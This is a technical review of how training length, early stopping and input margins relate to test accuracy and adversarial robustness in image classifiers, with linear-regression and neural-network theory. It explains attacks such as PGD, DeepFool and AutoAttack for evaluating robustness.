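# Training length, test accuracy and adversarial robustness: when they diverge and when to stop

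## Accuracy, input margin and training time

An image classifier takes the pixels of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which compute the label using a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Training sets these weights from labelled examples. A trained network can label new pictures very accurately and still mislabel a picture that someone has altered too slightly for a person to see. Researchers call these altered inputs adversarial examples, and a classifier is robust if small alterations do not change its answer. Accuracy and robustness both change during training, and they may peak at different times.

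### How a training run proceeds

An epoch is one full pass through the training examples. The training program takes the examples in small batches. For each batch, it computes a loss (a number that is high when the correct label gets a low score) and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets the size of those shifts. Practitioners usually use learning-rate decay, meaning they begin with a large rate and cut it later, often at a few fixed epochs. This makes plots against training time harder to interpret, because a curve can bend sharply when the rate is cut, largely regardless of the number of passes.

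A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights saved during training. A 200-epoch run that saves one per epoch leaves 200 classifiers to choose from. Early stopping means ending the run when a chosen measure is best, or going back to the checkpoint where it was best. The measure is usually accuracy on examples held out of training, but others can be used.

The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy. Write $f_k(x)$ for the score, or logit, that the network gives class $k$ on input $x$. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, write the loss on an example with true class $y$ as

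$$L(\theta,x,y)=\log\Big(1+\sum_{k\neq y}e^{f_k(x)-f_y(x)}\Big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights. The loss falls whenever the correct class pulls further ahead of its rivals, and it never quite reaches zero. So a network that already gets every training example right still has a loss to reduce, and unless something holds the weights back, further epochs go on pushing the scores apart. Training past the point where accuracy levels off therefore still changes the network.

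Standard training minimises the average of this loss over unaltered inputs. Adversarial training minimises it over inputs that an attack has already altered. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the second procedure its standard form:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

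The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the small input change $\delta$ that increases the loss most. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the altered inputs. In practice, each training step computes an attack on the current batch using the current weights, then updates the weights on the altered batch. The next step needs a new attack because the weights have changed.

### Four quantities, two of them easy to confuse

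Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the network labels correctly. With $\hat c(x)$ for the class with the highest score and $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ equal to 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise,

$$\text{clean accuracy}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1[\hat c(x_i)=y_i].$$

The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is the largest change an attacker may make, as measured by a chosen norm. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a common budget is $8/255$ in $\ell_\infty$, which lets each colour value change by at most 8 on its scale of 0 to 255. If all 3,072 values in an image change by that much, the change has an $\ell_2$ length of about 1.7, so budgets in different norms cannot be compared by their size alone.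 Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that these budgets are a crude model of real attackers, but argue that a classifier that fails within these budgets will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network still labels correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget. If $A$ is the collection of attacks and $a(x_i)$ the altered input that attack $a$ produces, then

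$$\text{robust accuracy}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{a\in A}\mathbf 1[\hat c(a(x_i))=y_i].$$

An input counts only if every attack failed on it.

The input margin is the distance from an input to the nearest point where the predicted class changes:

$$d_p(x)=\min_{\delta}\|\delta\|_p\quad\text{subject to}\quad\hat c(x+\delta)\neq\hat c(x).$$

Exact margins would be enough to calculate robust accuracy at every budget, since an input withstands all attacks of size $\epsilon$ when the network labels it correctly and its margin exceeds $\epsilon$. Robust accuracy at a single budget gives much less information about the margins. Suppose every margin shrinks from 0.4 to 0.2. The true robust accuracy changes only at budgets between 0.2 and 0.4. Before and after the change, it equals clean accuracy at a budget of 0.1 and is zero at 0.5. Two experiments can therefore disagree about whether robustness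 fell simply because one measured the average margin and the other measured robust accuracy at a single $\epsilon$.

The logit gap is the difference between the score of the predicted class and the next highest score. One run of the network gives it exactly, whereas the input margin of a deep network is intractable to compute. Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018) stress the difference between the two in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, because much of the literature calls both "margin". The gap is measured on the scale of the scores and the input margin on the scale of the pixels, so doubling every score doubles the gap but does not move the boundary between classes.

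Theorists use a rescaled version of the score gap called the normalized margin. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) defines it for networks in which multiplying all weights by $c$ multiplies the scores by $c^L$. It is the smallest correct-class score gap on the training set, divided by $\|\theta\|_2^L$ so that scaling up the weights does not increase it. Dividing the normalized margin by a Lipschitz constant, which caps how fast the scores can change as the input moves, gives a lower bound on the $\ell_2$ input margin of any training example. This bound can rise without the input margin itself rising. The term also varies between papers. *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018) uses "normalized margin" for an estimated distance divided by a measure of spread.

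### How confidence can grow while the margin shrinks

Think of the logit gap as height above sea level and the class boundary as the shoreline. The distance to the water depends on the height and on how steeply the ground falls away. Elsayed and colleagues obtain the corresponding formula by treating the scores as straight-line functions near $x$. For predicted class $c$ and rivals $j$,

$$d_p(x)\approx\min_{j\neq c}\frac{f_c(x)-f_j(x)}{\|\nabla_x f_c(x)-\nabla_x f_j(x)\|_q},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1.$$

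The gradient $\nabla_x$ contains the rate at which the scores change with each pixel. For $\ell_2$ distances, the denominator is the gradient's Euclidean length. For $\ell_\infty$ distances, it is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, because an attacker who can change every pixel by the same amount will change each one in its harmful direction.

A model can become more confident in a correct prediction while its estimated margin shrinks. Suppose that for one test image the gap is 2 and the gradient norm is 1 at an early checkpoint, which gives an estimated margin of 2. At a later checkpoint the gap is 6 and the gradient norm is 10, so the estimate falls to 0.6. With only two classes, the probability assigned to the predicted label rises from 88% to 99.8%. The prediction is correct both times, so the image's contribution to clean accuracy doesn't change. But an attacker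 with a budget of 1 fails at the earlier checkpoint and, if the estimate holds, succeeds at the later one. If the gradient norm had grown only to 2, the estimated margin would have risen to 3. The estimated margin therefore depends on how fast the gap grows relative to the gradient norm, and the loss on clean inputs constrains only the gap.

The slope may grow because the network learns patterns that predict the label well but that a tiny perturbation can reverse. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) propose that images contain such patterns and that standard training uses them as readily as any others. To test this, they added small adversarial perturbations to training images and relabelled each image with the class the perturbation was designed to produce, so the labels looked wrong to a human. A network trained on this set still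 reached good accuracy on the original test images. Brittle patterns therefore contribute to accuracy, and a network that learns more of them can become both more accurate on test images and more sensitive to perturbations. The experiment does not show when in training this happens.

The estimate is exact for linear classifiers. For other classifiers, its error depends on how much the scores curve between the input and the boundary, and *Neural Expansion* (2026) keeps the leftover curvature terms in the derivation and subtracts them from the gap. A numerical check in *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning* (2019) found the straight-line prediction typically accurate for ReLU networks, and more accurate for larger ones. However, its 200 test points lay between the boundaries of two similar classifiers, where one would expect a local estimate to do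 well. Hein and Andriushchenko turn the same ratio into a guarantee by replacing the slope at $x$ with the steepest slope anywhere in a surrounding ball. The label cannot change within the resulting distance, capped at the ball's radius. Finding that steepest slope quickly takes too much computation as layers are added, so most experiments rely on attacks.

### PGD and DeepFool

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, fixes a budget and looks for a change of label inside it. It starts at the original image or at a random point within the budget. With the weights held fixed, it computes how the loss responds to each pixel and moves every pixel by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. If a pixel has now strayed more than $\epsilon$ from its original value, the procedure pulls it back to the limit. Then it repeats. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget one round is

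$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\big),$$

with $\Pi$ for the pulling back. If the label has changed at the end, the attack has succeeded. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which suggests that other gradient methods would do little better. They also grant that isolated, much worse points could exist where no run happened to arrive.

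DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, introduced, has no budget. It looks for the shortest way out of the predicted class by applying the gap-over-gradient estimate again and again:

1. At the current point, compute the score gap to every rival class and the gradient of that gap.
2. Divide each gap by its gradient norm, and pick the rival whose boundary comes out nearest.
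3. Move straight to where that boundary would lie if it were flat.
4. If the label has not changed, go back to the first step from the new point.
5. Once it has changed, add up all the moves and lengthen the total slightly (by 2% in the original experiments), so that the point ends up clearly on the other side.

The length of the total perturbation is the estimate of the input margin. The procedure is greedy, and its inventors acknowledge that it may not find the smallest perturbation. The choice of method matters because the same network can appear five times as robust under a cruder attack. In the inventors' comparison on a small network for handwritten digits, DeepFool needed perturbations averaging 0.2 times the length of the image vector, while the older fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step, needed 1.0.

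### What an attack can prove

A successful attack proves that the margin is no larger than the perturbation it found. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes this as an upper bound on the minimum distortion, which may be far smaller. A failed attack proves nothing about the margin, because a better attack might have succeeded. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) offers a partial remedy, which is to rerun the same attack on a classifier altered so that an adversarial example certainly exists, and to disregard the attack's earlier failures if it fails again.

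This also applies to curves across epochs. If the DeepFool distance falls between epoch 10 and epoch 100, the margin may have shrunk, or DeepFool's estimate may have moved closer to an unchanged margin. Similarly, a rise could mean that the margin grew or that the estimate moved further from it.

Gradient masking is the best-known reason that gradient attacks overstate robustness. The gradient becomes tiny, noisy or misleading, so the attacks stall even though adversarial examples still exist. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traces one cause to large logits. When the probability of the correct class is close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is so small that the computer rounds it to zero. On one published CIFAR-10 model with a clean accuracy of 81.3%, a cross-entropy attack left robust accuracy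 at 79.7%, while a broader set of attacks brought it down to 40.2%. Dividing the logits by a constant, which changes no prediction, made ordinary PGD far more effective. Long standard training tends to enlarge the logits, so a fixed PGD test could weaken as the epochs pass, and the plot would show a late rise in robustness caused only by the attack failing.

That broader set is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein built from four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and one of these uses a loss that does not change when the logits are rescaled. The third searches for a minimal perturbation, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses random search without gradients. An input counts as broken if any of the four succeeds. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one of 49 published models, and the drop exceeded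 10 percentage points for 13 of them. An AutoAttack figure is still only an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

### The question

Robustness may follow one of three patterns during standard training. It may fall as clean accuracy rises. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Mickisch, Assion and colleagues, 2020) reports this pattern, with average DeepFool distances shrinking as test error fell. Robustness may also rise with clean accuracy, and Lyu and Li suggest that longer training could improve it. Or it may stay low until long after clean accuracy has levelled off and only then rise, a pattern known as delayed robustness. Adversarial training has a further complication, robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy falls on test inputs late in the run while still improving on training inputs.

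For a single run with saved checkpoints, let $t_{\text{clean}}$ be the epoch with the highest clean accuracy and $t_{\text{rob}}(\epsilon)$ the epoch with the highest robust accuracy at budget $\epsilon$. The central questions are whether these epochs coincide, which comes first if they differ, and what to measure during training to find $t_{\text{rob}}(\epsilon)$.

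## Theory: linear regression, where the best stopping time can be calculated

A deep network's best epochs for accuracy and robustness can only be found by experiment, because no formula describes its path through training. In linear regression, formulas give both the weights at every moment of training and the damage an attacker could do at that moment. *Robust Linear Regression* (Scetbon and Dohmatob, 2023) uses both to show when stopping early gives a robust model and when no stopping time does. In the paper's model, clean error is always lowest at the end of training, but the best time to stop for robustness may be the start, the end or somewhere in between, depending on the size of the attack.

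### The path of gradient descent

A linear model predicts a number from an input $x$ by taking the weighted sum $x^\top w$ of its features. Scetbon and Dohmatob draw inputs from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, whose diagonal holds the variance of each feature. The label is $x^\top w_0$ plus random noise, where $w_0$ stands for the true weights. Their main analysis assumes unlimited training data, so the noise averages out and has no effect on what the model learns. The clean error of a weight vector $w$ is then

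$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x^\top w-x^\top w_0)^2\big]=(w-w_0)^\top\Sigma\,(w-w_0)=\|w-w_0\|_\Sigma^2 .$$

Gradient descent starts at $w=0$ and moves against the gradient of this error, which is proportional to $\Sigma(w-w_0)$. With very small steps it becomes a differential equation called gradient flow:

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=-\Sigma\,(w-w_0),\qquad w(0)=0.$$

Write $u=w-w_0$ for the remaining gap. It obeys $du/dt=-\Sigma u$, so $u(t)=e^{-t\Sigma}u(0)$. The gap starts at $-w_0$, which gives

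$$w(t)=\big(I-e^{-t\Sigma}\big)\,w_0 .$$

If the features are uncorrelated and feature $j$ has variance $\lambda_j$, each weight follows $w_j(t)=(1-e^{-t\lambda_j})\,w_{0,j}$. It covers 63% of the distance to its true value by time $1/\lambda_j$, which is 1 unit of time for a feature with variance 1 and 100 units for a feature with variance 0.01. If the features are correlated, the same formula applies to the components of the weight vector along the principal axes of $\Sigma$.

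### The exact adversarial risk

Adversarial risk is the mean squared error after the worst change $\delta$ to the input within the perturbation budget $r$. The error is measured against the true value for the original input.

Take one input, and let $e=x^\top(w-w_0)$ be the error that the model makes on it without an attack. The change $\delta$ adds $\delta^\top w$ to the prediction. The most it can add is $r\|w\|_*$, where the dual norm $\|w\|_*$ is the largest value of $\delta^\top w$ over changes of length 1. For a Euclidean attack this is the ordinary length of $w$, and for an $\ell_\infty$ attack it is the sum of the absolute weights. The attacker pushes the prediction further in the direction in which it is already wrong, so the worst squared error is $(|e|+r\|w\|_*)^2$. Over all inputs, $e$ is Gaussian with standard deviation $\|w-w_0\|_\Sigma$, and the mean absolute value of a Gaussian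 is $\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80$ times its standard deviation. Expanding the square and averaging gives

$$E_r(w)=\|w-w_0\|_\Sigma^2+r^2\|w\|_*^2+2\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;r\,\|w-w_0\|_\Sigma\,\|w\|_* .$$

This is the true risk and not an estimate from an attack algorithm, so gradient masking cannot distort it.

Under Euclidean attacks, the first two terms move in opposite directions throughout training. Axis $j$ contributes $\lambda_j e^{-2t\lambda_j}w_{0,j}^2$ to the clean error, which can only fall with time, and $(1-e^{-t\lambda_j})^2w_{0,j}^2$ to the squared length of $w$, which can only rise. The cross term multiplies a falling quantity by a rising one, so it can rise or fall.

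By convention, the true value stays fixed when the attacker moves the input, even if the true function would give a different value at the new point. The true weights therefore have a nonzero adversarial risk of $r^2\|w_0\|_*^2$. Long training reduces robustness in this model because the correct answer is itself sensitive to the input.

### A useful feature that costs robustness

Take two uncorrelated features with variances 1 and 0.01, true weights $w_0=(1,3)$ and a Euclidean budget of $r=0.3$. The formulas give:

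| Time $t$ | Weights | Clean error | $r^2\lVert w\rVert^2$ | Cross term | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 1.090 | 0 | 0 | 1.09 |
| 1 | (0.63, 0.03) | 0.224 | 0.036 | 0.143 | 0.40 |
| 3 | (0.95, 0.09) | 0.087 | 0.082 | 0.135 | 0.30 |
| 100 | (1.00, 1.90) | 0.012 | 0.414 | 0.113 | 0.54 |
| ∞ | (1, 3) | 0 | 0.900 | 0 | 0.90 |

By $t=3$ the model has nearly finished learning the high-variance feature and has barely begun learning the low-variance one, so further training mainly fits the low-variance feature. That feature's values are typically around 0.1 in size. The true model multiplies them by 3, but they still account for only 0.09 of the 1.09 units of variance in the noiseless labels. The attacker's budget, however, doesn't depend on how much a feature normally varies. A shift of 0.3 is three standard deviations for this feature, and it moves the final model's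 prediction by 0.9. Training from $t=3$ to the end reduces clean error by 0.087 but increases the norm term by 0.818.

The lowest risk on the path is about 0.303, near $t=2.5$, but stopping anywhere from $t=2$ to $t=20$ gives nearly the same result, with a risk between 0.303 and 0.311. After the minimum, the risk rises slightly, dips again near $t=12$ and then keeps rising. *Adversarially Robust Estimate and Risk Analysis in Linear Regression* (Xing, Zhang and Cheng, 2020) proves that the risk is a convex function of the weights. (Scetbon and Dohmatob call it non-convex, but an average of maxima of convex functions is convex.) The risk can still dip twice because the path through weight space is curved, and a convex function can have several dips along a curved path. So even in two dimensions, a rule that stops at the first rise in risk is not guaranteed to find the best point.

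### When stopping early is enough

Small attacks do not call for early stopping at all. Xing and colleagues showed that the true weights minimise the adversarial risk under Euclidean attacks whenever

$$r\;\le\;\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{\|w_0\|_2}{\|w_0\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}},\qquad \|w_0\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}^2=w_0^\top\Sigma^{-1}w_0 .$$

The threshold comes from two opposing effects of moving the weights a small step away from $w_0$ to shorten them. The norm term falls in proportion to $r^2$ times the step, while the cross term, which is zero at $w_0$, rises in proportion to $r$ times the step. For small $r$ the rise is larger, so shortening the weights doesn't help. In the example the threshold is about 0.084. Large weights on low-variance features make $\|w_0\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}$ large and the threshold low.

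Above the threshold, full training can be arbitrarily bad. Scetbon and Dohmatob show that the ratio of its risk to the best achievable risk is at least $r^2\|w_0\|_2^2/\|w_0\|_\Sigma^2$, which in the example exceeds 80 at $r=3$. Once $r$ reaches $\sqrt{\pi/2}\,\|w_0\|_{\Sigma^2}/\|w_0\|_\Sigma$ (about 1.20 in the example), the most robust linear model has all its weights at zero, so the best stopping time is $t=0$. Between the two thresholds, the best stopping time never gets later as the budget $r$ grows. This is because the difference in risk between two stopping times is a quadratic in $r$ with exactly one positive root, so once the earlier stop becomes better, it stays better at every larger budget.

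For budgets between the two thresholds, the argument goes through ridge regression, which adds a penalty $\lambda\|w\|_2^2$ to the squared error. With unlimited data its solution is $(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}\Sigma w_0$. Xing and colleagues proved that the most robust linear model under Euclidean attacks always has this form, for a penalty that depends on $r$, $\Sigma$ and $w_0$. Gradient flow comes close to the same solutions. Set $\lambda=1/t$ and write $s=t\lambda_j$. Along axis $j$, ridge regression keeps a fraction $s/(1+s)$ of the true weight, and gradient flow keeps $1-e^{-s}$. Two inequalities connect them:

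$$e^{-s}\le\frac{1}{1+s},\qquad 1-e^{-s}\le1.2985\,\frac{s}{1+s}.$$

The left-hand inequality implies that the stopped model has no more clean error than the matching ridge model, and the right-hand one implies that its weights are at most 1.2985 times as long. Its risk at budget $r$ is therefore no higher than the ridge model's risk at budget $1.2985\,r$, which is at most $1.2985^2\approx1.6862$ times the ridge model's risk at budget $r$. So for every Euclidean budget, some stopping time gives a risk within a factor of 1.6862 of the lowest any linear model can achieve.

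The guarantee looks loose, at least for the example, where the best ridge penalty is about 0.09 and gives a risk of 0.294. Stopping at the matching time, $t\approx11$, gives a risk of 0.306, and the best stopping time gives 0.303, only 3% above the ridge optimum.

When all features have variance 1 and no correlation, early stopping is exactly optimal. Both methods then simply shrink $w_0$ towards zero, so they pass through the same models. The best stopping time has a closed form for budgets between $c=\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80$ and $1/c\approx1.25$:

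$$t^*=\ln\frac{1+r^2-2cr}{r^2-cr}.$$

At $r=1$ this gives $t^*=\ln2\approx0.69$, when every weight is halfway to its true value. Compared with full training, stopping there lowers the adversarial risk by only 10% and raises the clean error from zero to a quarter of the noiseless label variance. The formula also depends on $r$, so someone who does not know the attacker's budget cannot compute the stopping time, even with perfect knowledge of the data.

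### An attack that defeats every stopping time

These guarantees depend on the attack being Euclidean. A Mahalanobis attack allows larger changes in some directions than in others. Its budget is $\sqrt{\delta^\top B\delta}\le r$ for some positive-definite matrix $B$. Scetbon and Dohmatob construct a two-dimensional case with $\Sigma=I$ and

$$B=\begin{pmatrix}1/m&0\\0&m\end{pmatrix},\qquad w_0=\Big(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt m},\,1\Big).$$

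For large $m$, the attacker can move the first feature by up to $r\sqrt m$ and the second by only $r/\sqrt m$. The first feature contributes almost nothing to the prediction, so a robust model would ignore it and keep the second. Gradient descent never reaches that model because both features have variance 1, so their weights grow in fixed proportion along a straight line from zero to $w_0$. With $m=100$ and $r=1$, the best point on the line has an adversarial risk of about 0.91, while the weights $(0,1)$ have an adversarial risk of about 0.036. As $m$ grows, the ratio of the adversarial risk at the best stopping time to that of the best model grows without limit.

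The repair, called GD+, rescales the inputs by a matrix $M$ before running gradient descent and converts the weights back afterwards, which amounts to giving each feature its own learning rate. With $M=B^{1/2}$, some stopping time again gives a risk within a factor of 1.6862 of the optimum. In the example with $m=100$, the rescaled descent learns the safe feature at rate 100 and the exposed feature at rate 0.01, and stopping at $t=1$ gives a risk of about 0.036. Early stopping works when descent learns the features that are easy to defend before those that are hard to defend. Plain gradient descent does this under Euclidean attacks, because a high-variance feature needs only a small weight to explain a given amount of the label.

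Most image experiments use $\ell_\infty$ attacks, where a model's vulnerability depends on the sum of its absolute weights. Plain descent on uncorrelated features of equal variance then does well if the true weights are all of similar size. If they are all equal, the best stopping time comes within a factor of 1.1124 of the optimum. Descent can fail badly if a few weights are large and very many are tiny, because the tiny ones add up in that sum and descent keeps all the weights in proportion to their true values. Scetbon and Dohmatob prove that, for uncorrelated features and any $\ell_p$ attack, some rescaling restores the factor of 1.1124. But they derive the rescaling from the robust optimum, so computing it this way requires already having the optimal model. Their more practical method does not use early stopping. It estimates $w_0$ and $\Sigma$ from the data and directly minimises $(\|w-w_0\|_\Sigma+r\|w\|_*)^2$,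 a simpler stand-in for the risk. The result is within the same factor of the optimum, plus an error that shrinks as the estimates improve.

### Finite data without noise

With unlimited data, gradient descent converges to the true weights. When there are fewer samples than features, many weight vectors interpolate the data, meaning that they fit every training label exactly, and gradient descent from zero converges to the shortest of them rather than to the true weights. Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, asked whether avoiding that solution helps even when every label is correct.

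They also changed the attack. Their attacker may only make changes orthogonal to the true weights, so the true label never changes. The true weights then have no adversarial risk at all, and with unlimited data it would be best to train to the end. Any benefit of stopping early has to come from the shortage of data. For true weights of length 1, let $a$ be the error in the estimated weights along the true direction and $b$ the length of the part orthogonal to it. At budget $\epsilon$ the risk is

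$$a^2+(1+\epsilon^2)\,b^2+2\sqrt{\tfrac2\pi}\;\epsilon\,b\,\sqrt{a^2+b^2},$$

which is Scetbon and Dohmatob's formula with $b$ in place of $\|w\|_*$. Clean error counts $a^2$ and $b^2$ equally, whereas the attacker can exploit only $b$. A ridge penalty increases $a$ and reduces $b$, so it can lower the adversarial risk while raising the clean error.

The size of the benefit depends on how scarce the data are. With twice as many features as samples and $\epsilon=0.4$, the paper's asymptotic formula shows that the best ridge penalty lowers the adversarial risk only slightly, from 0.77 for the interpolating solution to 0.75, and raises the clean error from 0.50 to 0.52. With eight times as many features as samples, the interpolating solution has an adversarial risk of 1.09, worse than the 1.00 of a model that always predicts zero.

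These theorems are about ridge penalties. For early stopping, Donhauser and colleagues offer simulations and leave a formal proof to future work. They adversarially trained a logistic regression (a linear classifier) on 1,000 correctly labelled samples with 8,000 features, using $\ell_\infty$ perturbations. Stopping early gave clearly lower clean and adversarial error than continuing to train towards the limit.

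### Finite data with noise

Noisy labels make the damage much worse. In *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, Hao and Zhang (2024) studied linear regression under benign overfitting, where a model fits noisy training labels exactly and still predicts new inputs well. They proved that as the sample grows, the clean error of the shortest interpolating solution goes to zero while its adversarial risk goes to infinity, unless the noise is very weak. The mechanism is similar to that in the two-feature example. The model fits the noise by putting weight on many low-variance directions. These weights barely affect predictions on ordinary inputs, but together they make the weight vector very long, and the adversarial risk is at least $r^2$ times its squared length.

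Hao and Zhang also remark that without noise the interpolating solution is always robust. The apparent contradiction with Donhauser and colleagues arises because the two papers use different standards of robustness. Without noise, the shortest interpolating solution is a projection of the true weights and can't be longer than they are, so its risk can't grow without bound. Its risk can still be somewhat higher than a regularised model's, as the figures of 0.77 and 0.75 show.

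*On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (Peng and Yang, 2026) shows that, in regression on smooth functions, no training method can fit noisy data exactly and remain robust. The paper's lower bound holds for every method that fits the training labels to within some tolerance. If a noisy training point lies within the attacker's reach, the attacker can move the test input onto it, and the model will reproduce the noise it memorised there. More data puts more training points within reach and increases the largest noise value among them, so extra data can make an interpolating model less robust. A model that leaves residuals comparable to the noise avoids this loss of robustness.

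The closest thing to a theorem about stopping times on noisy data comes from Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*. They analyse gradient flow for a model that is linear in a fixed, infinitely large set of features, which is also an approximation to a very wide neural network. For a true function with smoothness $s$ in $d$ dimensions and $n$ samples, the best rate that any method can guarantee is

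$$r^{2\min(1,s)}+n^{-2s/(2s+d)} .$$

The first part of this rate is the error due to the attack, and the second is ordinary estimation error. Gradient flow with early stopping achieves the rate, but if training continues until the model fits the noise, its adversarial risk diverges. The paper also examines a specially designed kernel whose clean error still goes to zero when it interpolates, and proves that its adversarial risk becomes infinite after a finite training time, which could not be detected from clean error.

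The papers discussed here do not settle whether a single stopping time can keep both clean error and adversarial risk small. Hao and Zhang show that, under further conditions on the data, no ridge penalty keeps both small. Their result may not carry over to stopping times, because early stopping matches ridge regression less closely when data are finite. Sonthalia, Lok and Rebrova (2024), in *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression*, show that a stopped run solves a generalised ridge problem, in which the penalty may differ between directions. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) cites comparisons in which gradient descent stopped at its best time and ridge regression with its best penalty reach different clean errors.

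Adversarial training can also lead to a ridge solution. *Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) analyses it for linear regression with a fresh sample at every step. Up to constant factors, the risk evolves as it would in standard training with an adaptive learning rate and an adaptive ridge penalty. If the run converges, it reaches a ridge solution, which for very small steps is the optimum that Xing and colleagues found. The training objective then includes the penalty that early stopping imitates, and there is no noise to memorise because each sample is used only once.

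### From regression to classification

In regression, a weight vector with a larger norm gives larger predictions and larger errors under attack. A linear classifier uses only the sign of $x^\top w$, and its input margin is $|x^\top w|/\|w\|_2$, so only a change in the direction of the weights can affect its predictions or margin.

The direction does change in the two-feature example. Suppose the true label is the sign of $x^\top w_0$, and we use the weights from the table as classifiers. Between $t=3$ and the end of training, the low-variance feature raises clean accuracy from about 91% to 100%. Over the same period, the root-mean-square input margin shrinks from 1.00 to 0.33, and robust accuracy at a budget of 0.3 falls from about 75% to 36%.

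That calculation uses weights from squared-error training, which converges to $w_0$. Cross-entropy training does not converge to finite weights when the classes are separable, and its theoretical results vary more. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025) proves that a suitably stopped run approaches the best possible clean error on noisy labels as the sample grows, but it does not cover adversarial attacks. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* (Chen, Cao and Gu, 2021) proves that adversarially trained linear classifiers can fit noisy labels and still come close to the best clean and adversarial risks, provided the perturbations are moderate. Interpolating noise is therefore not always as harmful in classification as in regression.

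All of these models also fix their features before training begins. The variances in $\Sigma$ determine the order in which gradient descent learns the directions, and training cannot change those variances. A deep network learns its features during training, so it can amplify a faint pattern in the pixels into a strong input to its later layers. The order in which it learns patterns therefore need not follow the variances of the raw inputs.

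## Theory: what long training does to neural network classifiers

Theorists can follow how a neural network learns its features only in simplified cases. Four of their results seem to conflict but can all be true, because they measure different things and make different assumptions about the data. Lyu and Li prove that a guarantee of robustness strengthens as training continues. Two later papers prove that training leads to fragile networks even where robust ones exist, and another proves that fragile features dominate from the start.

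### A guarantee that grows with training

The margin theorem covers homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a constant $c > 0$ multiplies the scores by $c^L$. A fully connected network with $L$ layers is homogeneous if it has no biases (constants added to a neuron's input) and uses the ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero. As in a linear classifier, only the direction of the weight vector $\theta$ matters for robustness.

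Take two classes with labels $y=\pm1$. Let $q_n=y_nf(x_n)$ be the score gap in favour of the correct class on training example $n$, and let the loss be $\mathcal L=\sum_n e^{-q_n}$, which behaves like cross-entropy once the gaps are large. The theorem applies from the moment that $\mathcal L$ falls below 1, when every training example must be on the correct side. With $\rho=\|\theta\|_2$, the normalized margin is $\bar\gamma=\min_n q_n/\rho^L$. It can dip for short periods, so Lyu and Li track a smoothed version:

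$$\tilde\gamma=\frac{\ln(1/\mathcal L)}{\rho^L}.$$

The two versions differ by at most $\ln N/\rho^L$ for $N$ examples, and this difference shrinks to zero because the weights grow without limit. Under gradient flow, $\tilde\gamma$ never decreases.

The proof splits the movement of the weights into a part that lengthens $\theta$ and a part that turns it. Lengthening alone raises $\ln(1/\mathcal L)$ at least in proportion to $\rho^L$, so it cannot lower the ratio. Turning reduces the loss without lengthening the weights, so it raises the ratio. With $\hat\theta=\theta/\rho$ for the direction, the exact statement is

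$$\frac{d\ln\tilde\gamma}{dt}\;\ge\;L\Big(\frac{d\ln\rho}{dt}\Big)^{-1}\Big\|\frac{d\hat\theta}{dt}\Big\|_2^2\;\ge\;0 .$$

The link to the input margin takes one more step. Compute the score gap with the weights scaled to length 1, and suppose that it changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of change in the input. On every training example this gap is at least $\bar\gamma$, and it must fall to zero before the label can change. An attacker therefore has to move the input by at least $\bar\gamma/\beta$:

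$$d_2(x_n)\;\ge\;\frac{\bar\gamma}{\beta}.$$

For a two-layer network $f(x)=\sum_j v_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_j^\top x)$ whose weights, taken together as one vector, have length 1, the slope is at most $\sum_j|v_j|\|w_j\|\le\frac12\sum_j(v_j^2+\|w_j\|^2)=\frac12$. So every training example has an input margin of at least $2\bar\gamma$, and this lower bound grows with the normalized margin $\bar\gamma$.

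The true distance need not grow at the same rate as the normalized margin. Lyu and Li measured better robustness after long training on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but it did not grow at the same rate as the margin. They suggest that a change in the local slope may explain the difference.

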